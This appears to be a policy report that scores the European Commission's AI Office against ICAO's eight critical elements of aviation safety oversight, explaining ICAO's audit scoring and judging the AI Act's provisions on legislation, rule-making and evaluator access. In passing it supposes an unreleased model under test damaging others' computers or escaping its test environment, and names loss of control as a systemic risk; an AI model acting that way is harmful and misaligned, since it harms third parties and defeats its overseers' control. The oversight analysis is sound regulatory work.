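# Scoring the EU AI Office against ICAO's eight critical elements of safety oversight

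## What ICAO audits and what the EU AI Office oversees

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets safety standards for international air travel. Since 1999 it has also audited how well governments supervise aviation in their own countries. It uses eight "critical elements" for this, which range from having an aviation law to getting safety problems fixed. The much younger European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies developing general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. This report applies ICAO's elements to the AI Office because they describe what a public authority needs to make an industry comply with safety law.

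### Why ICAO audits the state and not the airline

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, which 52 states signed in Chicago in December 1944, created ICAO and now has 193 parties. Under the Chicago Convention, every state keeps full sovereignty over its airspace but also takes on duties. According to ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017), a guide for governments, Article 12 obliges a state to make sure that aircraft over its territory, and aircraft carrying its nationality mark anywhere, follow the rules, and to prosecute people who break them. Article 38 obliges it to notify ICAO where its own practice differs from the international standards in the Convention's 19 annexes. Under Article 33, states recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the issuing state's requirements meet the minimum standards.

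States recognise each other's aviation certificates, so an airline can fly into dozens of countries on certificates from its home authority. If that authority has too few inspectors, or they lack training, its certificates give little assurance to the passengers who rely on them abroad. ICAO therefore audits the home authority. It says it does not directly audit airlines, airports or other companies. Its most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", means that a state has let someone operate below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate safety risk. ICAO uses the term "safety oversight" for what a state does to make sure that people and organisations in aviation comply with its safety laws.

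By the early 1990s ICAO had reason to think that many states were not doing this well. Accidents had been rising since the late 1980s, and in 1992 its Assembly, where all member states sit, adopted a resolution that expressed concern about states' difficulties with oversight and reaffirmed that they were responsible for it. ICAO still had no way of checking. Some states complained about this in 1995, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, and ICAO began to assess states that volunteered. Within two years it had carried out 67 assessments, which confirmed a worldwide problem. Assad Kotaite, then president of ICAO's Council, told the aviation journalist Graham Warwick that the voluntary audits had found states that were poorly informed, short of funds or without the necessary national legislation. ICAO's audits today cover both funds and legislation.

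A voluntary programme covers only the states that choose to take part. The heads of the world's civil aviation authorities met in Montréal in November 1997 and recommended mandatory audits, and the Assembly agreed in a second resolution in 1998. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme started on 1 January 1999. Every state had to sign the same memorandum of understanding with ICAO, without changes, so that all would face the same criteria.

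The first audits covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO later widened them to all the safety annexes. Up to 2010, it worked in a fixed cycle in which each state had to host at least one audit. Since January 2013 it has used what it calls continuous monitoring. *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, a short official history by ICAO, explains that under this approach ICAO collects information about states all the time and plans its visits according to risk. By the start of 2025 it had audited 187 of its 193 member states.

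It is hard to tell how much safer the audits have made flying. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, charts fatal accidents falling well below the number expected if the best accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. ICAO credits the programme "together with other contributing factors", including better technology, but the chart cannot separate their effects. Repeat audits over the past decade are more relevant evidence, and their results are more mixed. A state's score rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15.

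### The eight critical elements

The elements that ICAO audits have been part of Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the annex on safety management, since 2013. A state that lacks one of them therefore falls short of an international standard. The names below are ICAO's, and the examples come from its manual.

| Element | What the state must do | Example from aviation |
|---|---|---|
| CE-1: Primary aviation legislation | Pass a law that empowers an authority to supervise safety and enforce the rules. | The law gives inspectors access to aircraft, facilities and records. |
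| CE-2: Specific operating regulations | Issue detailed rules that put the law and the international standards into practice. | An airline must submit its operations manual to the authority. |
| CE-3: State system and functions | Set up an authority with a clear task, enough staff and enough money. | The regulator and the state's own air traffic service report to different senior managers. |
| CE-4: Qualified technical personnel | Set minimum qualifications for technical staff and keep training them. | An examiner who tests pilots has qualifications similar to theirs or better. |
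| CE-5: Technical guidance, tools and provision of safety-critical information | Equip inspectors with procedures and tools, explain the rules to industry and pass on urgent safety information. | The authority quickly circulates an airworthiness directive, an order to deal with a fault in a type of aircraft. |
| CE-6: Licensing, certification, authorization and approval obligations | Check that people and companies meet the requirements before they start work. | An airline receives its certificate only after inspectors have reviewed its documents and visited it. |
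| CE-7: Surveillance obligations | Keep checking, to a plan, that they still meet the requirements. | Inspectors arrive unannounced to follow up a whistle-blower's report. |
| CE-8: Resolution of safety issues | Make sure that someone fixes each known problem in good time, with penalties if necessary. | The authority sets a deadline for a corrective plan and can suspend the certificate of an airline that does not comply. |

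ICAO divides the eight elements into two groups. CE-1 to CE-5, the "establishment" elements, cover what a state has to create, such as laws, an authority, a trained inspectorate and written procedures. CE-6 to CE-8, the "implementation" elements, cover how the state then uses these to issue certificates, inspect the holders and resolve the deficiencies it finds.

A state can establish a safety oversight system without implementing much of it. ICAO scores a state by the share of applicable audit questions that it satisfies. At the end of 2024, the average score was 78.3% for primary legislation and 57.1% for the resolution of safety issues, the lowest of the eight elements. Over the ten years to 2024, the averages for the five establishment elements rose by 9.6 percentage points, while those for the three implementation elements rose by a little under 4.

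The division between establishment and implementation elements is not sharp, though. States do better on approvals (74%), an implementation element, than on qualified staff (63.2%), an establishment element, so CE-1 to CE-5 are not always easier. ICAO also notes that some establishment elements include implementation. Under CE-4, for example, a state has to run a training programme as well as set one up.

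### What the AI Office is and whom it supervises

The AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. It belongs to the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, and works under that department's annual management plan. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the Office before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act, the law that the Office now enforces. The Office investigates possible breaches and helps to prepare decisions, but the Commission makes the formal decisions.

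Besides supervising, the Office must, under the same decision, support the accelerated development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. The organisation chart on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page shows six units. One deals with AI safety and another with regulation and compliance; the rest cover robotics, innovation policy, health and AI "for societal good".

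The AI Office supervises "providers" of general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, such a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites a recital of the Act under which a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters (the numerical values it learns in training) and was trained on a large amount of data. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the American companies covered.

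Article 53 of the Act requires all these providers to keep technical documentation, hand it to the AI Office on request, and give the companies that build on their models the information those companies need. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

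"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The main test is the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk for other reasons, such as its capabilities or number of users. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

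Article 55 adds heavier duties. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that sets out how they can meet their duties.

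Providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, which range from requesting information to imposing fines, took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026. During that year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they handle systemic risk. The Office plans to keep using these dialogues first and to use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

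These dates stayed the same when the EU delayed other parts of the Act. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published during negotiations on the omnibus, that delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

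The Commission has had since early 2024 to put in place the rules, organisation, staff and procedures that ICAO would call the establishment side of oversight. By December 2026 it has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so a lack of fines is weak evidence of poor oversight. A lack of qualified staff or written procedures would be harder to excuse.

### Why an aviation list might suit an AI regulator

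Apart from their names, the elements contain little that is specific to aircraft. They cover whether the overseer has legal authority, staff who understand what they inspect, and a routine for following up on what they find. An authority that supervises AI developers needs these things as much as one that supervises airlines.

ICAO has itself adapted the list for other tasks. Its audits of aviation security, which deal with threats such as hijackers and bombs, use eight parallel elements with only modest changes. Surveillance becomes "quality control", with tests and surveys alongside audits and inspections, and the last element also covers the response to "acts of unlawful interference". ICAO also uses the list to assess accident investigators, but leaves out CE-6 and CE-7, which do not apply to their work. It has also adapted the programme to regional safety oversight organisations, to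 which several states can delegate some of their supervision. These organisations resemble the AI Office more closely than national authorities do.

All of these uses are within aviation, however, and two differences could make the critical elements a poor fit for AI oversight. ICAO measures states against international standards that the states themselves have agreed, and AI oversight has no comparable set of standards. Aviation also relies on certificates, whereas the AI Act does not require a provider to obtain a licence before it releases a model, which makes CE-6 awkward to apply. ICAO has faced a similar problem with air navigation services, which it does not require states to certify. For those services, it treats CE-6 as covering how the state ensures that they comply with safety law.

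Nobody appears to have published an assessment of the AI Office against ICAO's elements before, and ICAO had no part in this one. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) draws lessons from audit regimes in other industries about who should test advanced models, but it is about testing models rather than the fitness of the regulator. *International governance of civilian AI*, a 2023 report by Robert Trager and colleagues cited in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), is closer to this assessment. It proposes certifying jurisdictions, which would put governments under examination much as ICAO does.

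## How ICAO scores a state and how to adapt the method

ICAO's score for a state is the percentage of applicable audit questions for which the state can produce adequate evidence. Deciding what evidence is adequate is harder than calculating the percentage, and ICAO has fixed rules for it. An outsider scoring the AI Office can keep most of these rules, but not the one on missing evidence, because an outsider, unlike ICAO's auditors, cannot ask to see internal files.

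### From question to finding

ICAO calls its audit questions "protocol questions" and derives them from the Chicago Convention, the standards in the annexes and its own guidance. It assigns each question to one critical element and one audit area, such as airworthiness or personnel licensing. The 2020 edition had 790 questions. A 2024 edition applies to audits that start after 1 July 2025. According to ICAO's *Update on USOAP CMA SSP Protocol Questions* (2026), its new questions on safety management apply to audits that start after 1 August 2026.

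In one airworthiness question under CE-8, for example, ICAO asks whether the state's inspectorate orders a special evaluation, or restricts operations, when reliability monitoring points to a decline in safety. The guidance for this question is in ICAO's *How to Conduct PQ Self-Assessment and Submit/Update Corrective Action Plans (CAPs)* (2024), a training module for governments. Auditors should review examples of actions taken, so a written procedure is not enough. If the state does not supervise airlines' reliability programmes at all, the answer is automatically "not satisfactory", even if the state has found no problem.

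Each question receives one of three verdicts. It is "satisfactory" if the state complies with all the guidance for that question, "not satisfactory" if the state falls short on any point, and "not applicable" if the subject of the question does not exist in that state. ICAO gives no partial credit, so a state that meets four points out of five gets the same verdict as a state that meets none.

Before an audit, the state answers the questions itself and uploads evidence. According to ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011), which ICAO has since revised, the auditors then study the state's documents and visit to examine records and equipment and interview officials. They may also visit airlines and other companies, accompanied by the authority, but any safety problem they notice there can only become a finding against the state. ICAO's headquarters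 reviews the draft findings, and the state can comment before ICAO publishes the final report.

The burden of proof is on the state. ICAO's *Overview of the USOAP CMA* sums up the approach as "Show me". If evidence is missing or insufficient, the question is rated not satisfactory or keeps that rating, and ICAO issues a "finding", its term for a recorded deficiency. Each finding now concerns exactly one question, whereas in 2011 ICAO could group several questions into one finding.

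The state must then submit a corrective action plan that sets out who will do what by when. In the training module's timetable, the state has 45 days from the final report to submit its plan, and ICAO has 60 days to review it. In the module's example, the inspectorate has begun to attend the airlines' reliability meetings and has collected their existing reports. It has not finished setting up a process for special evaluations or started to define possible restrictions.

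To close a finding, the state must resolve every deficiency listed in it, and ICAO must verify the evidence. A good plan alone does not improve the score. ICAO can often check a new law or procedure from its headquarters, but it requires a visit or a remote session with the state for corrections under CE-6 to CE-8, the elements that concern practice.

### How ICAO calculates the score

ICAO calls its score "effective implementation" and calculates it as follows:

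**Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

Suppose ICAO puts 100 questions to a state. Ten concern the design and manufacture of aircraft, which nobody in that state does, so 90 apply. If the state satisfies 63, its effective implementation is 63 ÷ 90 × 100, or 70%. If it later closes nine findings, it satisfies 72 questions and its score rises to 80%.

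ICAO uses the same formula for each critical element and each audit area. It also calculates an implementation score from the questions under CE-6 to CE-8 alone. In the invented example, 40 of the 90 applicable questions might belong to those elements. If the state had at first satisfied 22 of them and 41 of the other 50, its overall score of 70% would have hidden an implementation score of only 55%.

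Another score covers "priority" questions, which have a significant impact on operational safety. ICAO expects a state that scores badly on these to correct the deficiencies urgently. A similar score for AI oversight would need a defensible way to choose the most important questions, but general-purpose AI has no accident record comparable to aviation's to guide the choice.

A score can also change when the state has done nothing, because ICAO adds, merges and deletes questions in each new edition. New questions on safety management start as "undetermined" and do not affect the score until ICAO has audited them. Scores from different editions are therefore not strictly comparable. The AI Office's scores would not be either if a later assessment used different questions.

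### Significant safety concerns

Percentages give all findings equal weight, but some are too dangerous to wait for an ordinary corrective plan. ICAO calls these "significant safety concerns". They arise when a state lets the holder of an approval operate below the minimum requirements, both the state's own and those in the international standards, and this puts international aviation at immediate risk. Only the state's own requirements have an obvious counterpart in AI, the duties in the AI Act.

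Under the 2011 procedure, the audit team leader tells the state about a suspected concern as soon as the team discovers it, so that the state can act at once. A committee at ICAO headquarters then decides whether to confirm it. If the state does not show in time that it has dealt with the problem, ICAO notifies all member states, which can take any action they consider necessary. A concern can also arise without a visit. According to ICAO, a state that does not answer a mandatory request for information properly or on time may receive a finding or, if applicable, a significant safety concern.

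ICAO says a significant safety concern means that a state's oversight is insufficient, not necessarily that there is a specific safety deficiency. The term is easy to misread as a warning about a particular airline.

### Whether to audit the AI Office or the Commission

ICAO audits a whole state, so its findings can concern a law that only parliament can change or a budget that the finance ministry controls, as well as the aviation authority's work. An assessment of AI oversight has to have a similarly broad scope.

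The assessment could cover the AI Office alone. The Office does the daily work of supervision, and a narrow boundary would keep the many Commission staff who have nothing to do with AI from raising its score. But assessing the Office alone would lead to the finding that it cannot fine anyone, which is true but misleading, because the Commission can.

ICAO faces a related problem when states delegate work to a regional body. It holds that the states remain ultimately responsible. They still need enough staff of their own to deal with the regional body and process the information it provides.

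The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is subject to ICAO's monitoring under a working arrangement, according to its *Cooperation with the International Civil Aviation Organisation (ICAO)*. EASA keeps checklists that compare EU rules with ICAO's standards, and its member states can use this information in their own checklists. However, EASA's checklists do not show whether an individual member state complies.

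The AI Act goes further than delegation. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. EU member states therefore do not remain responsible for this supervision, whereas they would remain responsible for aviation tasks they delegated. The closest parallel in aviation is an exception to ICAO's rule, Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, which lets the state where an aircraft is registered transfer responsibility itself to the state where the aircraft's operator is based.

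The Commission holds the powers and delegates the work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. By ICAO's reasoning, the body to audit is the Commission, acting through the AI Office, and this assessment follows that reasoning. It counts the powers that the Commission can use on providers of general-purpose models, and it counts staff, money and procedures only if they help supervise those providers. National authorities that enforce other parts of the Act are outside the assessment.

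With this choice, a gap in the AI Act lowers the CE-1 score even though the Commission cannot amend the Act alone. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it. ICAO likewise counts a weak aviation law against a state even if the state's aviation authority has asked for a better one. A poor CE-1 result is therefore not necessarily a criticism of the AI Office's staff.

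### Which questions to ask

Most of ICAO's protocol questions are too closely tied to aviation to be translated for AI. ICAO (2025) lists 186 questions on airworthiness and 143 on aerodromes and ground aids in the 2020 edition, but only 36 on legislation and organisation together. An assessor who kept only the questions that make sense for AI would be left with an arbitrary subset.

ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* is a better source because it describes each element in more general terms. Some of its requirements apply to the AI Office almost unchanged. For example, a state must give its oversight staff guidance on conflicts of interest, and should have a method for working out how many staff it needs. This assessment uses 40 questions based on the manual, five for each element. ICAO has neither written nor approved these questions.

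With five questions per element, each element contributes equally to the total. There is no strong evidence that legislation matters exactly as much as surveillance, but unequal weights would also need a justification, and they would give the assessor another way to influence the result. In 2011, ICAO's published overall figure was the average of the eight elements' results, which weighted them equally. Its current formula pools all the questions, so elements with more questions count for more. The two methods give the same result when every element has five applicable questions.

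A short list produces coarse scores. One verdict moves an element's score by 20 percentage points and the total by 2.5, so small differences mean little. A longer list would give a finer scale, but many of the extra questions would concern internal matters that an outsider cannot check. Choosing the questions also still requires judgement, although tying each one to the manual limits the assessor's freedom.

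### What counts as evidence

ICAO expects different evidence for different elements, and outsiders are more likely to see similar evidence for some elements than for others. The middle column of the table below gives examples from ICAO's overview, and the right-hand column gives an estimate of what is likely to be public for the AI Office.

| Element | Evidence ICAO expects | What an outsider can probably see |
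|---|---|---|
| CE-1 | Laws and treaties | All of it |
| CE-2 | Regulations, and procedures for amending them | The rules, but not always the internal procedures |
| CE-3 | Organisation charts, job descriptions, budget decisions, the process for working out staffing needs | Charts and some budget figures |
| CE-4 | Minimum qualifications, training plans and training records | Qualifications in job advertisements, but hardly any training records |
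| CE-5 | Manuals, procedures and checklists | Guidance for companies, but few instructions for staff |
| CE-6 | Completed checklists, issued approvals, letters to and from companies | Very little, unless the Commission or a provider publishes it |
| CE-7 | Surveillance plans and inspection reports | General descriptions of the work |
| CE-8 | Letters about deficiencies, enforcement procedures, fines and suspensions | Procedures and formal penalties, but few letters |

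An outsider who applied ICAO's rule strictly would mark a question as not satisfactory whenever the public record contained no evidence. The rule is fair when ICAO applies it, because the state knows the question and can hand over the relevant file. The AI Office has had no such opportunity, and it may have good reasons to keep some files confidential, such as protecting a provider's trade secrets or a continuing investigation. An outsider's strict scores would therefore partly measure how much the Commission publishes.

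Giving the Commission the benefit of the doubt would create the opposite problem, because an authority that published nothing about its surveillance would get full marks for it. Leaving out the unanswered questions would be no better, because the score would then rest mainly on laws and published guidance, which are the easiest to check but show the least about practice.

This assessment therefore adds a fourth verdict, "not shown", and calculates two scores.

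| Verdict | When it applies | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | Public evidence shows that the Commission, acting through the AI Office, meets every part of the question. | Pass | Pass |
| Not satisfactory | Public evidence shows that it falls short on at least one part. | Fail | Fail |
| Not shown | Public evidence settles the question neither way. | Fail | Pass |
| Not applicable | The subject of the question does not exist in this field. | Left out | Left out |

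In the formulas, *S* is the number of satisfactory questions, *N* the number that are not satisfactory and *U* the number not shown:

**Low score (%) = S ÷ (S + N + U) × 100**

**High score (%) = (S + U) ÷ (S + N + U) × 100**

Suppose again, with invented figures, that all 40 questions apply and that 20 are satisfactory, eight are not satisfactory and 12 are not shown. The low score is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, which is what ICAO's rule would give if the public record were the only evidence. The high score is 32 ÷ 40, or 80%, but it assumes that every unseen file would satisfy an auditor, which is unlikely for any authority. The gap of 30 points is the share of questions that cannot be settled from the public record.

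The range between the two scores accounts only for missing evidence, so the correct figure could lie outside it if a verdict of "satisfactory" or "not satisfactory" is wrong. The range is not a statistical margin of error, and its midpoint has no special meaning.

Missing evidence counts as "not satisfactory" when the missing item would have to be public if it existed, and as "not shown" when it would not. Laws and guidance that companies are supposed to follow have to be public, so a thorough search that finds none is good evidence that none exists. An inspector's checklist can exist without anyone outside the Office knowing about it, so failure to find one proves little.

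The Commission's own documents count as evidence that a rule, a unit or a procedure exists. For questions about practice, a general statement, such as that the Office monitors providers, counts only if it comes with some particulars of what the Office has done. A plan or promise does not count as evidence of practice.

A more basic objection to scoring on public documents is that, by ICAO's own standards, the figures for the AI Office are not effective implementation scores. ICAO sometimes carries out a "documentation-based audit" without a visit, for instance where the security situation is too dangerous. This does not by itself produce an effective implementation score, even though ICAO has the state's cooperation, which an outsider lacks. Nobody should therefore use the figures to rank the AI Office among states that ICAO has audited. They are more useful for comparing one element with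 another, as long as the reader also looks at how many questions in each are "not shown".

### When a question does not apply

Marking a failed question "not applicable" can raise an authority's score without any improvement in its oversight. An authority that satisfies two of an element's five questions scores 40%. If the assessor decides that two of the three failed questions do not apply, the score rises to 67%.

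Excusing the AI Office from every question about something the AI Act does not require would respect the legislators' choices but hide gaps in the law. In ICAO's example, questions about overseeing aircraft design and manufacture do not apply to a state where nobody does that work, until the situation changes. If the state had aircraft manufacturers but no rules for them, the questions would apply.

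The same test works for AI. A question counts as "not applicable" only if the activity or risk behind it does not exist among general-purpose models. If it does exist but the Act handles it differently from aviation law, the question has to address the purpose of the aviation requirement, not its form. The hardest case is the lack of a licence under CE-6, which needs separate treatment.

### Whether four months is long enough

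Fifteen of the 40 questions concern CE-6 to CE-8. Whether these questions should count yet is debatable, because the Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old.

ICAO's own practice offers some support for waiting. States had more than eight months to study the 2024 questions before ICAO began using them, and new safety management questions stay outside the score until ICAO has audited them. An assessor could treat the 15 questions the same way and score the AI Office only on what it has established. This would also avoid penalising the Office for unfinished investigations that could reasonably take longer than four months.

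On the other hand, the Office had a year to prepare for enforcement after providers' duties took effect. Providers keep releasing models while the Office gains experience, and ICAO's formula makes no allowance for new authorities. Leaving out the 15 questions would also remove two of the three elements on which states do worst on average. The score would then describe the Office only on paper, and the main reason for using ICAO's list is that it also covers practice.

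This assessment counts the questions but allows for the short period in its verdicts. The verdicts depend on whether the work has begun and follows a recognisable process, not on how much of it the Office has completed. The absence of fines counts as a failure only if there is public evidence of a serious breach and the Commission has had time to respond but has done nothing.

A question about how the Office responds to breaches is scored "not shown" if there is no public evidence of a breach, because an outsider cannot tell whether the Office looked and found nothing, resolved a breach privately, or did not look. Results for CE-1 to CE-5 and CE-6 to CE-8 are reported separately so that readers who think it is too early to judge practice can disregard the second figure.

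### Scoring without international standards

Not every ICAO audit question measures a state against international standards, and the eight critical elements depend on such standards to very different degrees. The method can therefore still be useful for AI, which has no international standards comparable to aviation's.

Under the manual's definitions, CE-1 requires a state's aviation law to be consistent with the Chicago Convention, and CE-2 requires its regulations to conform to the annexes. CE-3, CE-4, CE-5 and CE-8 have no such requirement. They call for things like adequate funds, minimum qualifications, up-to-date guidance and a documented process for resolving safety issues, which an auditor can look for in any field.

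CE-6 and CE-7 are in between because inspectors check that companies meet "established requirements". The state sets these requirements, but in aviation they come largely from the annexes.

Individual protocol questions vary in the same way. Under CE-6, ICAO asks whether the authority makes sure that airlines develop pilot training on collision-avoidance equipment, and refers auditors to a standard in Annex 6. For the CE-8 question about declining reliability, ICAO refers them only to a guidance manual. The idea behind the CE-8 question, that a supervisor should act on signs of growing danger, does not depend on an international agreement.

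ICAO has also changed its definition of safety oversight in a way that makes the method easier to adapt. The first two editions of the manual, from 1999 and 2006, defined oversight as the means by which states ensure effective implementation of the international standards and recommended practices. The current definition refers instead to national safety laws and regulations. Those laws still have to reflect the annexes, but oversight now means enforcing the law that applies.

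For the AI Office, the applicable law is the AI Act, so the questions under CE-1 and CE-2 are whether the Act gives the Commission the powers a supervisor needs and whether the detailed rules are clear enough to enforce. Under CE-6 and CE-7, the "established requirements" are the Act's duties for providers. The voluntary Code of Practice helps show what those duties mean.

This substitution removes an external check on the law itself. ICAO compares a state's aviation law with the annexes, so a state cannot get full marks by carefully enforcing a weak law. Without that check, a jurisdiction that imposed only a few easy duties on AI developers and enforced them well could score higher than one with demanding duties and patchy enforcement. The scores can measure how well equipped the Commission is to enforce the AI Act and whether it has begun to do so, but not whether full compliance with the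 Act would make the most advanced models safe.

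## Law and detailed rules (CE-1 and CE-2)

CE-1 (primary legislation) and CE-2 (detailed regulations) cover public documents, so an outsider can judge them with more certainty than the other elements. The verdicts below refer to the AI Act as amended by the omnibus in July 2026.

### What ICAO asks of the law

ICAO wants a law that suits the size and complexity of the industry. The law should give inspectors access and empower the authority to issue and amend detailed regulations, restrict operations, suspend or revoke approvals, and impose fines. It should also set up an independent body to investigate accidents. These requirements lead to five questions about the AI Act.

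| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Does the law cover the activities that create the risk? | Not satisfactory |
| 1.2 Does it name an authority with the power to make and amend rules? | Satisfactory |
| 1.3 Does it give inspectors access to facilities, staff, records and the product? | Not satisfactory |
| 1.4 Does it provide a legal basis for restrictions and fines? | Satisfactory |
| 1.5 Does it provide for independent accident investigation? | Not satisfactory |

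The text of the law settles all five questions, so the low and high scores for CE-1 are both 40%.

### Models that never reach the market

ICAO expects aviation law to apply to people outside aviation if their activities create a hazard. For example, anyone who wants to put up a structure that could endanger aircraft should have to notify the authority and ask for its approval.

The AI Act instead places its duties for general-purpose models on anyone who places such a model on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing.

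A company that trains a model and uses it only for its own work does not supply it to anyone. The Act covers this case for AI systems, the products that companies build around models, because a company that uses its own system in the EU "puts it into service". The Act has no such provision for models. A developer could therefore spend months using a model more capable than anything it sells without having to give the AI Office a risk assessment.

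The Act covers some of what happens before release. For example, the duty to notify the Commission that a model will reach the computation threshold can arise well before training ends. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. But these duties fall on providers, and a company that never intends to release a model can argue that it is not that model's provider. It might also rely on an exclusion for models that serve only scientific research and development.

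This gap matters because models can pose risks before their release. Article 55 names development as a source of systemic risk. Thieves can steal a model before its launch, and the Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control, which can happen before a model has any customers. Question 1.1 is therefore not satisfactory.

Older models are a smaller problem. Those on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, so two similar models can have different duties for up to two years because of their launch dates. This alone would not have justified a failing verdict. New laws often give existing products extra time, the gap will close at the deadline, and the most capable models in use in December 2026 are newer than the cut-off date.

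### Incidents during testing

It is less clear whether the Act covers an incident that happens while a provider is testing an unreleased model. If such a model has live internet access during a test and seriously damages another company's computers, the provider may have to report this as a serious incident under Article 55.

The provider could reply that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. It could add that the Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system*, and that an unreleased model is not yet part of any system on the market.

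The Commission could answer that the exclusion does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and that a test involving other people's computers takes place in those conditions. It could add that Article 55 mentions development, and that a company with other models on the market is already a provider. However, the Act's detailed rules on real-world testing concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies build into regulated products. The legislators may not have had a general-purpose model under test in mind when they wrote the exception.

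The text supports both readings. Even on the Commission's reading, the provider would have to report only death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model's escape from its test environment would not be a serious incident if it led to none of these outcomes. The problem is an unclear rule, so it counts under CE-2 and not under question 1.1.

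### The power to make rules

In the Act, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The Commission can change the computation threshold, the criteria for designating a model and the lists of what providers must document. It does this through delegated acts, which change or supplement less essential parts of a law. It can also set procedures for evaluations and fines.

The Commission cannot give providers entirely new duties, but ICAO does not expect an aviation authority to be able to do that. If the AI Office judged the Code of Practice inadequate, the Commission could issue common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission itself controls whether that condition is met, so question 1.2 is satisfactory.

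### Access to the model, but not to premises or staff

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents that the provider has to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach first. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

Access to the model itself is subject to more conditions. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the answers to a request for information are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate the systemic risks of one of the most advanced models. Either way, it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. ICAO wants inspectors to have "unlimited and unrestricted" access. The difference is small for models with systemic risk, because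 the Office can investigate their risks without evidence of a breach.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access an evaluation can include. It can cover the source code, the hosting infrastructure and the model's weights (its trained parameters). Evaluators can examine and alter the system's state while they interact with the model. They can ask for the same access as the provider's own employees, or more if the evaluation needs it. The European Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do.

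For the model, this is close to what ICAO wants for aircraft. The powers over a provider's premises and staff are much weaker.

| What inspectors should be able to reach | What the Commission can demand from a provider of a general-purpose model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Any document or information necessary to assess compliance | Nothing obvious |
| The product | The model, its weights and its source code | A right to look without one of the two grounds |
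| Facilities | Technical access to the hosting infrastructure | A power to enter offices or data centres |
| Staff | Answers from the company, which its lawyers can supply | A power to interview employees |

Article 92 provides only for technical access to the model. A generous reading of "infrastructure" might include a visit to a data centre, but an implementing regulation cannot create a power that is missing from the law it implements.

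An evaluator can examine an AI model from anywhere, so visits matter less for this task than they do in aviation. But providers must also protect the model's physical infrastructure, and an evaluator has to visit to check locks and guards. Interviews would help to show whether staff follow the company's written procedures.

The omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), provides for on-site inspections of companies whose AI systems the Office supervises. These include systems that a developer builds on its own model. The Office may therefore be able to visit a developer about its chatbot but not about the model inside it. Question 1.3 is not satisfactory.

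### Industry's objections to deep access

The strongest criticism of the access rules came from companies that thought they went too far. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet firms, called the access in the draft "unlimited" in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It wanted the Commission to prefer application programming interfaces, through which software sends questions to a model, and to ask for more access only as a last resort. It described employee-level access as a dangerous precedent.

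Giving evaluators access to a model's weights raises a serious security concern because anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas an aircraft is hard to steal during an inspection. Each additional person or computer with access is another possible leak. But an evaluator who can only send questions through the provider's interface sees only what the provider lets through. Filters may hide abilities that would reappear if someone stole the weights and ran the model without them.

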